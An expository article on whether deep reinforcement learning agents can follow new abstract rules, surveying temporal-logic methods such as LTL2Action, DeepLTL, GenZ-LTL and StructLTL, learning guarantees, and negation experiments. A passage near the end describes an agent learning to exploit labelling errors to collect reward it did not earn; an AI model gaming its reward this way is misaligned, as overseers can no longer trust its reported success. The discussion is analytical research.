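# Abstract rule following by deep reinforcement learning agents

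## Rules, episodes and the agents that must follow them

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to choose actions by rewarding some outcomes and not others. Its best-known early successes came in Atari video games and the board game Go, where the rules stay the same throughout training. In abstract rule following, by contrast, the condition for success changes from one run of the task to the next, and the agent must act on the current condition, even if it never came up in training. People do this with little effort. Someone who can obey "fetch the cup and stay off the carpet" can obey "fetch the ball and stay off the grass" the first time they hear it. Researchers have long disputed whether a network can learn to do the same from reward, and the answer affects how far people can trust such an agent with an objective they have only written down.

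### How reward trains an agent

An agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. The state is the complete situation of the environment at one step, and the observation is the part of the state that the agent's sensors receive. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number and is often zero. A policy is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. In deep RL, a neural network computes this function, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run from start to finish, after which the environment resets.

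The agent is trained to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.998, a reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps adds only about 0.37 to the return. Finishing early increases the return, and a detour around a forbidden area reduces it, even when the rule requires the detour.

To describe tasks that change, researchers add a variable called the context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard version, in which the environment draws a context c at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context may alter the starting layout, the physics, what the sensors pick up, or what earns reward. A context that determines what earns reward is a rule. A policy that receives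 only the observation then cannot reliably choose the right action, because the same observation requires different actions under different rules. The policy therefore takes both as input and is written π(a | o, c), the probability of action a given observation o and rule c.

Most early work on generalisation did not vary the rules. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, 20 varied the reward, and none varied only the reward.

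### Sixty rules for one small world

For example, an agent might control a robot on a walled floor with five zones, coloured red, blue, green, yellow and purple. At the start of each episode, the environment places the zones at random and draws a rule such as "red, then blue, avoiding green". Every rule requires the agent to reach one colour and then a second, and to stay out of a third until it has finished. With five choices for the first colour, four for the second and three for the forbidden one, there are 60 possible rules. The agent earns 1 for completing the rule, −1 for entering the forbidden zone too early and 0 at every other step. The episode ends when the agent completes or breaks the rule.

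This is a simplified version of a real test. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) placed a simulated robot among eight zones, two of each of four colours, with a limit of 1,000 steps. They gave it instructions in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses a harder version with eight colours and one zone of each.

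Suppose an agent trains on 48 of the 60 rules, with the other 12 held back. It could master the 48 by treating each rule as an arbitrary label and learning a separate routine for it, or by learning what "first", "then" and "avoid" require and applying them to the colours in each rule. Either approach can produce near-perfect training scores, but performance on a held-out rule can distinguish them. An agent that memorised routines has none for a new rule such as "yellow, then red, avoiding purple", while one that learned the three roles can follow it without learning anything new. The test has to be zero-shot, with no further training on the new rules, because extra practice would let the memorising agent add twelve more routines.

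The choice of the 12 test rules also matters. Of the 60 rules, 12 begin with red. If those are held back, the agent never has red as its first target in training. That is a harder test than one in which every colour has already filled every role and only the combinations are new. Kirk and colleagues call the easier test combinatorial interpolation, and use extrapolation for tests that go outside the range of the training values.

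The test also needs a baseline, because an agent that ignored the rule would still satisfy some of the 60. Suppose an agent visits the colours in a fixed order and, before entering each new one, revisits the earlier ones in every possible order. Given enough time, it succeeds on all 12 rules that forbid the last colour it enters, on 6 that forbid the fourth and on 2 that forbid the third, which is 20 of the 60, or a third. On a balanced split, this agent would do about equally well in training and in testing, so its generalisation gap (training score minus test score) would be close to zero. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on that gap alone for much the same reason, since a policy that acts at random has no gap either. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained a control agent that never received the instructions, to find out how well an agent could do without them.

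Real agents have performed poorly on combinations held out of training. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a Minecraft world on some pairings of three verbs (visit, pick up, transform) with objects such as pigs and sheep. It succeeded in 99.8% of episodes with the trained pairings but only 34.8% with new ones. They then added a term to the training objective that encouraged the difference between the network's representations of "visit pig" and "pick up pig" to match the difference between those of "visit sheep" and "pick up sheep". Success on new pairings rose to 99.5%. However, the designers had built in the knowledge that verbs and objects vary independently.

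The first version of that agent lacked systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a known operation correctly to things that never accompanied it in training. The idea comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" will also understand "Mary loves John". In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) treated it as a matter of degree, since human reasoning is not perfectly systematic either. They obtained a good deal of it without any special training objective. Their agent learned to find every object in a simulated 3D room but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. They caution that lifting in that simulation hardly depends on an object's shape, so the new instructions required much the same movements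 as the old ones.

### How a rule arrives, and where it can get lost

An agent can receive a rule as a formula, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning, or as prose, in which case it must handle synonyms and irrelevant sentences. The rule may also be left unstated, so that the agent must discover it by acting and observing what earns reward.

The sixty-rule example has to change if the agent must discover the rule itself. If one step into the forbidden zone ends the episode, the agent learns which colour to avoid too late to use the information, because the next episode brings a new rule. A test of hidden rules therefore has to allow mistakes, for instance by giving the agent several attempts under one rule within a single episode. The agent also needs memory to carry what it learns from one attempt to the next. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent across many such tasks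 so that it adapts to a new one within an episode, without changing its weights.

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which giving the agent direct access to the context did not always help. How best to provide the context remains an open question.

An agent has to get through several steps between receiving a rule and obeying it, and it can fail at each of them. With "red, then blue, avoiding green", the agent has to take in the rule, but a network that has settled into something like the tour described above earns a fair amount of reward without doing so. It has to tie the words to objects, so that "green" picks out the green zone. It also has to combine the parts correctly, because the same three colours in the same roles can make different paths legal. One test task in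 *DeepLTL* (2024) forbids green only between yellow and blue, whereas the sixty-rule example forbids the third colour from the start.

The agent also has to track its progress. With the same view of the floor, it should head to red before its first visit there and to blue afterwards, so the current observation and the original rule are not enough to determine what it should do. Either the network needs a memory of the episode, or something must remove each part of the rule as the agent completes it. Finally, the agent has to act on the rule by steering around green and reaching blue before time runs out.

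Many of these failures look alike from outside, because the robot drives into green and the episode ends with −1. The score alone does not show which step failed, and experiments differ in how many of the steps they leave to the network. Vaezipoor and colleagues supplied an error-free labelling function, which identifies the basic facts that hold at each moment, such as "the agent is in the red zone". Their software then updated the instruction automatically, which spared the network most of the work of tracking progress. In a second experiment by Oh and colleagues, the agent had to track its own progress. It got a list of instructions, no signal when it had finished one, and a reward for the instructions only when it had carried out all of them correctly.

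Agents other than small simulated robots also lose their place in a task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI concedes that earlier models sometimes mistook a message sent mid-task for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI claims that the new model keeps track of them. In goal misgeneralisation, a different kind of failure, the agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

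### Agents from scratch and agents built on language models

An agent trained from scratch learns only from its task environments, so it learns how to respond to the word "avoid" only from episodes in which avoiding something was rewarded. A language-model agent starts from a large language model, a network already trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text, and is usually trained further by reinforcement learning.

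Language-model agents belong to the subject because of that further training. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, define their agent as a policy that takes a goal and an observation and produces reasoning followed by an action. Each episode has a goal, and the agent is rewarded only at the end. This policy has the form π(a | o, c), with the rule stated in prose. In the web shopping example from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the observation is the current page together with the instruction, the action is a line of text that stands for a search or a click on "buy now", and the environment returns the next page and a reward.

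*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training language models with rewards. In the older one, the model gives one response and receives one score, and the episode ends after that single step. In "agentic" RL, the model acts over many steps and sees only part of the situation, as the robot on the floor does. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn through it to work through a long chain of thought before they answer.

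It is less clear how much of the resulting skill comes from reward. Szot and colleagues observe that RL on a language model mostly samples and refines behaviour that the pretrained model already supports. In their coding test, the starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best existing RL method they compared reached a 64% success rate on single attempts and could not exceed that 69%. Their own method, which makes the model write out varied strategies before it acts, reached 73%, so reward did take the agent a few percentage points beyond what the starting model could solve.

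Pretraining also makes it unclear whether a rule has really been held out. When an agent is trained from scratch, the experimenter knows exactly which 48 rules it has seen. A language model has very probably seen sentences like "go to the red square and keep off the green one" in many forms before its first episode. Success on the other 12 rules would show that it can follow them, but would be little evidence that it learned to do so from reward.

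### The charge of 2016

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) argued in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* that the deep RL systems of the day lacked the ability to reason on an abstract level, which made transfer between tasks, analogy and reasoning from hypotheses hard to achieve. They named four shortcomings. Deep RL needed very large amounts of data and learned slowly. It was brittle, so a network that did well on one task often did very poorly on another that was almost the same. It was strictly reactive, with no planning or causal reasoning. It was also opaque, because nobody could easily extract the reasons for an action.

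A beginner soon notices that the paddle and ball in Pong are like those in Breakout. A conventional deep RL system, they argued, has to build up a statistical picture of the situations it meets gradually, and misses the similarity. They thought it needed a representation with compositional structure, made of elements that combine and recombine in an open-ended way, and that a vector of fixed size was inadequate for this. They proposed a hybrid system in which explicit symbols guide the choice of action.

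For the sixty rules, the charge implies that a conventional deep RL agent will do well on the 48 and badly on the 12. Garnelo and colleagues did not test this, since the games in their experiments gave the agent no rule to read. The 34.8% that Oh and colleagues measured a year later fits the charge. Their 99.5% is harder to reconcile with it, because they needed only a change to the training objective to reach it, though a defender could fairly say that this change built in compositional structure.

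The criticism also covers more than rule following. An agent could pass all 12 held-out rules and still find nothing in common between Pong and Breakout. Garnelo and colleagues also left open that neural networks might themselves implement the symbolic components they wanted, so if a plain network passes, a critic can always reply that it has learned symbols of its own. Experiments can test the narrower claim that a deep RL agent will not follow a rule it has never encountered unless its designers build in explicit symbols.

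## Rules written in temporal logic

The English rule "red, then blue, avoiding green" doesn't specify whether the robot may cross blue on its way to red, or whether green stays off limits once the robot has finished. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, every formula has exactly one meaning, so whoever writes the rule has to settle both questions. A computer can also generate millions of such formulas and check whether a run satisfies them. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that training on English instructions instead requires people to assemble a large set of instructions, with matching rewards, for every environment.

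### The zone rule as a formula

An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are either true or false at each time step. In the zone world, "red" is true whenever the robot is in a red zone. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) work as in ordinary logic, and four operators deal with time:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the following step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
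- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

"Until" is enough to define "eventually" and "always". F φ means the same as "true U φ", and G φ the same as ¬F¬φ.

The zone rule becomes:

¬green U (red ∧ (¬green U blue))

The robot must stay out of green until it has reached red and then blue. It may cross blue on the way to red, and it may enter green after it has finished.

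Formulas that look much like this one can mean something else. A robot can satisfy F(red ∧ F blue) ∧ (¬green U blue) by touching blue, driving through green, and only then going to red and back to blue. F(red ∧ F blue) ∧ G¬green puts green off limits forever. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of 1 as soon as the run so far guarantees that the formula holds, −1 as soon as the run rules it out, and 0 otherwise. Under the "always" version, a robot never collects the 1, even after visiting red and blue in order, because it could still enter green later. Using "until" avoids this problem because the robot can finish the task.

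### Rewriting the formula after each step

This reward depends on the past, since entering blue earns 1 only after a visit to red. Kuo and colleagues had given the policy a recurrent network, which can carry information forward from earlier steps. Vaezipoor and colleagues used a procedure called progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza had developed for planning. Progression rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains.

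Let σ be the set of propositions that are true at the current step. Progression works through the formula with five rules:

- A proposition p becomes true if p is in σ, and false if it is not.
- ¬φ becomes the negation of whatever φ becomes.
- φ ∧ ψ becomes the "and" of whatever the two parts become.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)), where prog(φ) is whatever φ becomes.

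"φ until ψ" is satisfied, under the rule for "until", if either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds from the next step.

Suppose the robot starts on bare floor, so σ is empty. "Red" becomes false, which makes the bracket after the first "until" false. ¬green becomes true, so the whole formula stays the same. When the robot enters red, the bracket becomes ¬green U blue, and the whole formula becomes (¬green U blue) ∨ (the original formula). Any run that satisfies the original also satisfies ¬green U blue, so the second half is redundant. Vaezipoor and colleagues ran a simplifier called Spot after each step to remove such redundant parts.

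| Where the robot is | Formula after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | ¬green U (red ∧ (¬green U blue)) | 0 |
| Red | ¬green U blue | 0 |
| Bare floor | ¬green U blue | 0 |
| Blue | true | 1 |

If the robot enters green before the last row, ¬green and the target of the "until" are both false. The formula then becomes false, the reward is −1 and the episode ends.

Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that, with progression, the best policy that receives only the current state and formula achieves the same expected discounted return as the best policy with access to the whole episode so far. Their proof uses an earlier theorem of Bacchus and Kabanza, that a run satisfies a formula exactly when the rest of the run, from the next step on, satisfies the progressed formula. Basing rewards on whether the progressed formula has become true or false therefore gives the same rewards as checking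 the full history. The state and formula together then form a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current pair and the action, so remembering earlier steps cannot improve on the best policy that ignores them.

The theorem is about the best possible policy. It does not show that a network will find that policy or handle a formula from outside its training. It also concerns discounted return, which is not quite the same as the probability of obeying the rule.

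### What LTL2Action learned

Vaezipoor and colleagues' agent, LTL2Action, encodes the formula with a graph neural network. The network treats the formula as a tree, with propositions at the leaves and operators at the internal nodes, and passes information up to the root. The root's final vector represents the whole formula, and the policy receives it together with the observation.

Most of their tests used LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each on two squares, and a limit of 75 steps. One family of training formulas consisted of "avoidance" rules like the zone rule, with up to two sequences to complete in parallel and up to three stages in each. This family contains over 970 million rules, so most test formulas were new to the agent. Its average total reward on the test formulas was 0.98 out of 1, and it was also 0.98 when sequences had six stages, twice the training maximum.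 A comparison agent that processed the original formula with a recurrent network, without progression, averaged 0.32 on the ordinary rules and −0.03 on the long ones.

Progression probably explains much of the success with long rules. Each completed stage disappears from the formula, and the agent's next task tends to be near the root of the tree. The network that reads the formula also mattered, since replacing the graph network with a recurrent one, while keeping progression, lowered the reward on six-stage rules to 0.42. Every agent did worse on rules with three parallel sequences than on the ordinary rules. LTL2Action earned 0.57 on the parallel rules, or 0.64 if its formula reader was first trained in a toy world where each action makes one proposition true. Since a violation counts as −1, a reward of 0.57 means the agent succeeded in at most 79% of episodes.

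All of these rules used the same twelve letters and the same sentence patterns as in training, so the results show only that the agent could follow new and longer combinations of familiar parts. Other experiments have tested whether an agent can apply "not" to an object it had only ever been told to reach.

To explain why they gave the agent the whole formula instead of just the next target, Vaezipoor and colleagues describe a building with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room contains a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green one. The rule is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". What they call a myopic agent receives only "go to blue", so it has no reason to prefer either room and succeeds half the time.

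### Paths through an automaton

LTL2Action has to learn what "until" means from reward. In DeepLTL (2024), an algorithm handles that meaning by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with the combinations of propositions that move the automaton along it, and some states are marked as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

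Four states are enough for the zone rule: "start", "red reached", "finished" and "failed". Entering red leads from "start" to "red reached", and entering blue then leads to "finished". Entering green from "start" or "red reached" leads to "failed". "Finished" is the accepting state, and its only arrow leads back to itself, so a robot that gets there has satisfied the formula whatever it does next.

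DeepLTL searches the diagram for paths that lead to acceptance and turns a path into a sequence of conditions. The zone rule becomes "reach red, avoid green", then "reach blue, avoid green". A recurrent network reads this sequence from the last condition to the first, and the policy acts on the result. Because the network's input contains no temporal operators, it only has to learn to reach some things while avoiding others, and to take the later conditions into account.

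The automaton also lets agents train on rules that never end, such as GF blue ∧ GF green, which means "keep returning to blue and to green". Progression never reduces such a formula to true, so an agent trained with LTL2Action would receive no reward for following it.

### One subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) simplified the network's task further. Its method, GenZ-LTL, also builds an automaton, but deliberately gives the policy only the current condition. The agent trains on single subgoals, never on a complete formula. Each subgoal has one thing to reach and a possibly empty set of things to avoid.

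GenZ-LTL also changes what the robot senses. In the zone world, the robot has a separate lidar reading, a ring of distances, for every colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two readings that don't identify colours, one for the target and one for everything to avoid. The second reading contains the shortest distance in each direction across all the colours to avoid.

This makes all sixty rules identical to the network. "Red, then blue, avoiding green" and "yellow, then red, avoiding purple" both become two problems in a row, each of which is to reach the target and keep out of the hazard. If the designer holds back 12 rules and trains the agent on the other 48, it will follow the 12 as well, but the designer has supplied the knowledge that all colours work alike.

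The method's other main change is in how it handles violations. An agent with rewards of 1 and −1 will trade safety for speed. With a discount factor of 0.998, suppose a shortcut along the edge of green cuts a run from 400 steps to 350, and any slip into green would come around step 250. The shortcut increases the expected return as long as the risk of slipping is below about 4%. To rule out that trade, Guo and colleagues define a function h that is positive in a zone to avoid and zero or less elsewhere, and train a second network to estimate the highest value that h will reach from the current state onwards. The policy maximises return while keeping this estimate at or below zero wherever possible. A learned weight that varies from state to state enforces this condition.

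Guo and colleagues tested five methods on 16 formulas, eight in LetterWorld and eight in the zone world, with 500 runs per formula. The table gives success and violation rates, in per cent, for five of the formulas. In the remaining runs, the agent neither satisfied nor violated the formula.

| Formula | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d | 51 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
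| ¬(f ∨ g) U (a ∧ (¬b U c) ∧ F(d ∧ (¬e U f))) | 20 / 47 | 75 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| (green ∨ blue → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | 94 / 2 | 97 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | 39 / 38 | 88 / 9 | 97 / 2 |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F(green ∧ (¬blue U magenta))))) | 8 / 49 | 78 / 12 | 97 / 1 |

In words, the formula in the top row is "reach a and then c without touching b in between, and reach d at some point". LTL2Action satisfied it in only 51% of runs, which is surprising after its near-perfect rewards in 2021. Each family of rules in the 2021 experiments used either "eventually" or "until", while this formula uses both. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to formulas unlike those in training. If they are right, LTL2Action had learned the patterns of its training formulas more than the meaning of the operators. The score comes from a rival's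 paper and so deserves a little caution, but a second group also found LTL2Action weak, as described below.

GenZ-LTL violated each of the 16 formulas in at most 2% of runs. Rules without an end were harder. In runs ten times as long as those in training, the agent had to keep returning to the blue and green areas and never enter the yellow or magenta ones. GenZ-LTL broke this rule in 7% of runs, and DeepLTL broke it in 39%.

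Guo and colleagues also gave the agents a rule with an impossible option, "avoid yellow until you are either in blue and green at once, or in magenta", on a floor where blue and green do not overlap. The other methods tended to get stuck trying to reach blue and green at once. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit for each subgoal and switches to another option when the limit passes.

### Looking ahead again

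GenZ-LTL also has the locked-door problem of 2021. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) shows this by adding a trap to the zone world. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all green zones vanish for the rest of the episode. A robot told to visit purple and green in any order must therefore start with green. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of episodes, about as often as an agent that picked the order at random. DeepLTL, which receives the whole sequence, reached 90%, and the new method, StructLTL, reached 95%.

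The main evaluation shows the same pattern. On the five formulas that do not depend on this kind of planning, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes and StructLTL in 93% to 99%. On the three that do, GenZ-LTL's success rate fell to 49% to 65%, while StructLTL's stayed at 92% to 94%. LTL2Action ranged from 18% to 91% over the eight formulas, even though Jackermeier and colleagues trained it with a curriculum that the original version lacked.

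StructLTL, like DeepLTL, conditions the policy on a whole path through the automaton, but it describes the condition for each step differently. DeepLTL lists every combination of propositions that would complete the step. For example, if four propositions, a to d, can all be true at once and a step requires a without c, the list is {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. This list grows quickly with more propositions. StructLTL instead computes the shortest equivalent formula, a ∧ ¬c.

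A small network then builds a representation of this formula from its parts. It has a learned vector for each proposition, and it applies the same learned transformation to the vector of any proposition with a "not" in front. It adds up the vectors joined by "and", and then the results joined by "or", with another learned transformation after each sum. An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current step based on the later steps of the path, and learns how much weight to give each one. In an ablation, a version that saw only the current step learned quickly at first but levelled off below the full method.

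In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) encoded the formulas with a graph network. When the 2026 team put a graph network back in for comparison, it learned fast and then became unstable.

The best evidence of systematic generalisation comes from a simulated warehouse, where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. "Carrying a crate", "carrying a vase" and "in region A" can all be true at once. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", then tested them on conditions that joined three. On three rules that only required the robot to bring a crate and a vase to a given place, StructLTL succeeded in 95% to 97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 70% to 78%. On three more that also required it to put both objects down there, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 96% and DeepLTL in 4% to 12%. GenZ-LTL's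 way of using the sensors does not work in the warehouse, because the observations do not divide into identical parts for each proposition. A version without it succeeded in 45% to 77% of episodes on the six rules.

StructLTL did worse than the reduced version of GenZ-LTL on one ordinary warehouse rule (80% against 93%), and in the zone world GenZ-LTL usually finished in fewer steps. Still, StructLTL's result on held-out warehouse rules is hard to attribute to a designer removing the difference between trained and held-out rules, because the network had to combine three conditions after training with two. The architecture did help, since it represents "and" as a sum that can take any number of terms.

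### What the designer still supplies

All of these agents owe much of their competence to work done outside the network. Someone writes the formula and chooses the propositions. Software then either rewrites the formula or builds the automaton, and tracks progress. In the worst case, the time needed to build an automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although in the warehouse it took less than half a second per rule. StructLTL also needs a list of which combinations of propositions can occur. In some designs the symbolic part does more, such as giving rewards stage by stage or blocking unsafe actions.

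The labelling function is the most important of these parts because the others depend on it. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume that it makes no errors, Guo and colleagues that it is known, and Jackermeier and colleagues that it gives the true labels. Their success rates therefore do not measure how well the agents would perform with a camera and an imperfect detector. However, the progression rules show how a labelling error would change the instruction.

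If the detector reports red when the robot has only driven past it, the formula shrinks to ¬green U blue, and the robot goes to blue and collects its reward without visiting red. If the detector misses a real visit to red, the robot stays in the red zone with an instruction to go to red. If it misses a visit to green, a violation counts as a success. A false report of green permanently turns the formula to false, so even rare errors are a serious problem on long tasks. At one false report of green per thousand steps, about a third of 400-step runs would be wrongly recorded as violations.

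An agent could also learn to exploit labelling errors during training. It earns reward when the labelling function outputs labels that satisfy the rule, so if a spot on the floor is reliably mislabelled "red", the agent has an incentive to go there. An evaluation that used the same function would count this as success. Jackermeier and colleagues list the dependence on true labels as a limitation, and suggest learning the function from sensor data or using large pretrained models as detectors.

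### Why no fixed amount of practice is enough

Even with perfect labels, there is a limit on the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees that learning can give. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains this result, which goes back to two 2021 papers, one by Alur and colleagues and one by Yang, Littman and Carbin. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee if, after a certain number of samples, it has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

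No algorithm has a PAC guarantee for LTL in general, and the simple formula "eventually reach the goal" is enough to show this. For example, a robot in a corridor can keep trying a door on the left, or enter a side room and wait at a second door, but it cannot come back from the side room. In building A, only the side-room door can open, with a small probability x at each step. In building B, only the left door can open, with the same probability. Because the robot has unlimited time, the right choice reaches the goal with probability 1, and the wrong choice never reaches it.

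An algorithm with a guarantee would have to fix its number of samples, N, without knowing x. If x is 1/(100N), then in about 99% of cases no door opens during practice, so the two buildings produce identical data and the algorithm will choose the same policy for both. If that policy stays in the corridor, it fails in building A, and if it goes into the side room, it fails in building B. The policy could try the left door for a while and then switch, but x can always be small enough to make that wait too short.

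Discounted rewards do allow PAC guarantees, but these are less reassuring than they sound, because a wrong choice can also be nearly optimal. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.998 and x at one in a million, the goal is so far in the future that even the right choice has an expected return of only about 0.0005. Both choices are therefore nearly optimal.

The same effect can make an agent prefer to gamble. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another is slow but certain to reach the goal eventually. The slow action is best for the task "eventually reach the goal". But if it has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the goal at each step, its discounted return is about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the gamble. Alur and colleagues proved that, for some formulas, no discounted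 reward chosen without knowing the environment avoids this kind of mismatch. The mismatch also affects LTL2Action, because the theorem about progression concerns the policy with the best discounted return, which can be the policy that chooses the gamble.

Yang, Littman and Carbin showed that guarantees are possible for finitary formulas and no others. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. One example is "Reach red within 1,000 steps." Every success or violation of the zone rule also shows up after finitely many steps, but the rule isn't finitary because a robot can wander for any length of time before either happens. Adding a time limit makes the rule finitary, and a reward of 1 at step H for having satisfied it then represents it exactly.

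Guarantees also exist when the designer knows which transitions are possible, or knows a minimum probability for every possible transition. For example, if that minimum is one in a thousand and a door stays shut through 10,000 attempts to open it, the door almost certainly never opens.

The experiments with finite rules all had time limits (75 steps in LetterWorld and typically 1,000 in the zone world), so in effect they tested finitary rules. This does not give the agents a PAC guarantee, because the number of samples such a guarantee requires depends on the number of states. That number must be finite, and a robot that steers by lidar across a continuous floor has infinitely many possible states.

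## Learning what "not" and "or" mean from few examples

An agent that obeys both "find a ball" and "find something that is not a ball" may have learned what "not" does to any noun, or it may have learned "not a ball" as a single name for the other things it has seen. An experimenter can find out which by teaching an agent the names of all the objects, using "not" with only some of them, and then testing "not" on the rest. Jackermeier and colleagues designed StructLTL to treat "not" as a separate operation, while a network without that design has to learn to do this from reward.

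### Negation in a simulated room

Hill and colleagues ran this test in the 3D room where their agent had learned to lift objects. The agent sees the room in first person and chooses among 26 actions that move its body, turn its gaze or grip things. To find an object, it must come within two metres and keep its gaze on the object for five time steps, which takes about 20 actions in total. In the negation test, the room contained two objects. When one was a box, the agent earned a reward for finding it if the instruction was "find a box", and for finding the other object if the instruction was "find something that is not a box".

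The agent's design is deliberately simple, and no part of it is built to treat the word "not" differently from a word like "box". Convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image, process what the agent sees, and a recurrent network processes the instruction word by word. A second recurrent network combines the two and outputs the agent's actions.

In training, the agent learned to find every object by name, but it saw "not" used with only 6, 40 or 100 of them. The test used "not" with eight other objects, including a teddy, a racket and a rubber duck.

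| Objects used with "not" in training | Accuracy on trained negations | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent that picked an object at random when told "not a teddy" would score about 50%. The agent trained on six objects scored 40%, so the instruction did affect its choice, but it made the agent go to the teddy more often than to the other object. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned "not x" as the set of all the other objects in the negation training. "Not a candle" would then mean "basketball, book, bottle, comb or cuboid block", and a list like that doesn't help the agent choose between a teddy and a racket. The agent still knew the word "teddy" from "find a teddy", where going to the teddy had always earned the reward, and this is probably why it favoured the teddy.

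A score of 78% is a large improvement, but it is some way from mastery. An agent could reach it by applying "not" correctly in only 56% of episodes and guessing in the rest. The comparison between training sets is also complicated because the kind of object changed along with the number. The set of 100 leaves out three of the original six objects and consists largely of furniture and household goods.

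Verbs were much easier for the same agent. After learning to put some objects on a bed or a tray, it put other objects there with over 90% accuracy. One likely reason is that "find a teddy", "lift a teddy" and "put a teddy on the bed" all require the agent to go to the teddy first, whereas "not a teddy" requires it to go somewhere else. A network that treats a new instruction like the most similar one from its training will do well on the verbs but badly on the negation.

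Hill and colleagues found that variety of viewpoint mattered too. When the "putting" training included only three objects, the agent in the 3D room placed new objects correctly in 63% of episodes, compared with 40% for an agent in a flat grid world seen from above. Centring the grid world's view on the agent raised the grid-world score to 60%. In a separate test on new combinations of colour and shape, an agent that could move around scored 100%, and a nearly identical network trained on still images scored 80%. Hill and colleagues think seeing the same objects from many angles works like extra training data.

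### Six objects and a network that fits the grid

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) set out to show in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that six examples can be enough for an agent to learn "not". If "not" always took about a hundred, agents could learn it only in rich and varied environments. Shanahan also co-wrote the 2016 criticism of deep RL.

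The experiments used two grid worlds. In one, modelled on Minecraft, every object is a random pattern of 9 × 9 pixels, and the instruction appears as a row of pictures above the map. For example, "get something different from copper" is a picture of copper followed by a symbol for "not". In the other, MiniGrid, the objects are coloured shapes and the instruction is text. Software splits longer instructions into single steps, much as progression does, so the network deals with one "not" or one "or" at a time.

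The "six" refers to objects, from which León and colleagues generated 42 training instructions: 6 positive ones, 6 with "not" and 30 with "or". For the "or" instructions, some episodes had to contain only one of the two named objects. If both had always been there, an agent could have earned full reward by fetching the one named first.

León and colleagues' agents differed mainly in their convolutional layers. Each layer moves a grid of weights, the kernel, across the image by a fixed number of pixels, the stride. For the Minecraft world, they designed a network that twice applies a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 3. This shrinks each 9 × 9 tile to 3 × 3 and then to a single cell, so each cell of the output describes exactly one tile. They call such a network strongly aligned with its environment. A standard network from Atari research starts with an 8 × 8 kernel and a stride of 4, so its windows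 straddle the borders between tiles and mix parts of neighbouring objects. They also tested a ResNet, the kind of image network Hill and colleagues had used, and class it as weakly aligned with this world.

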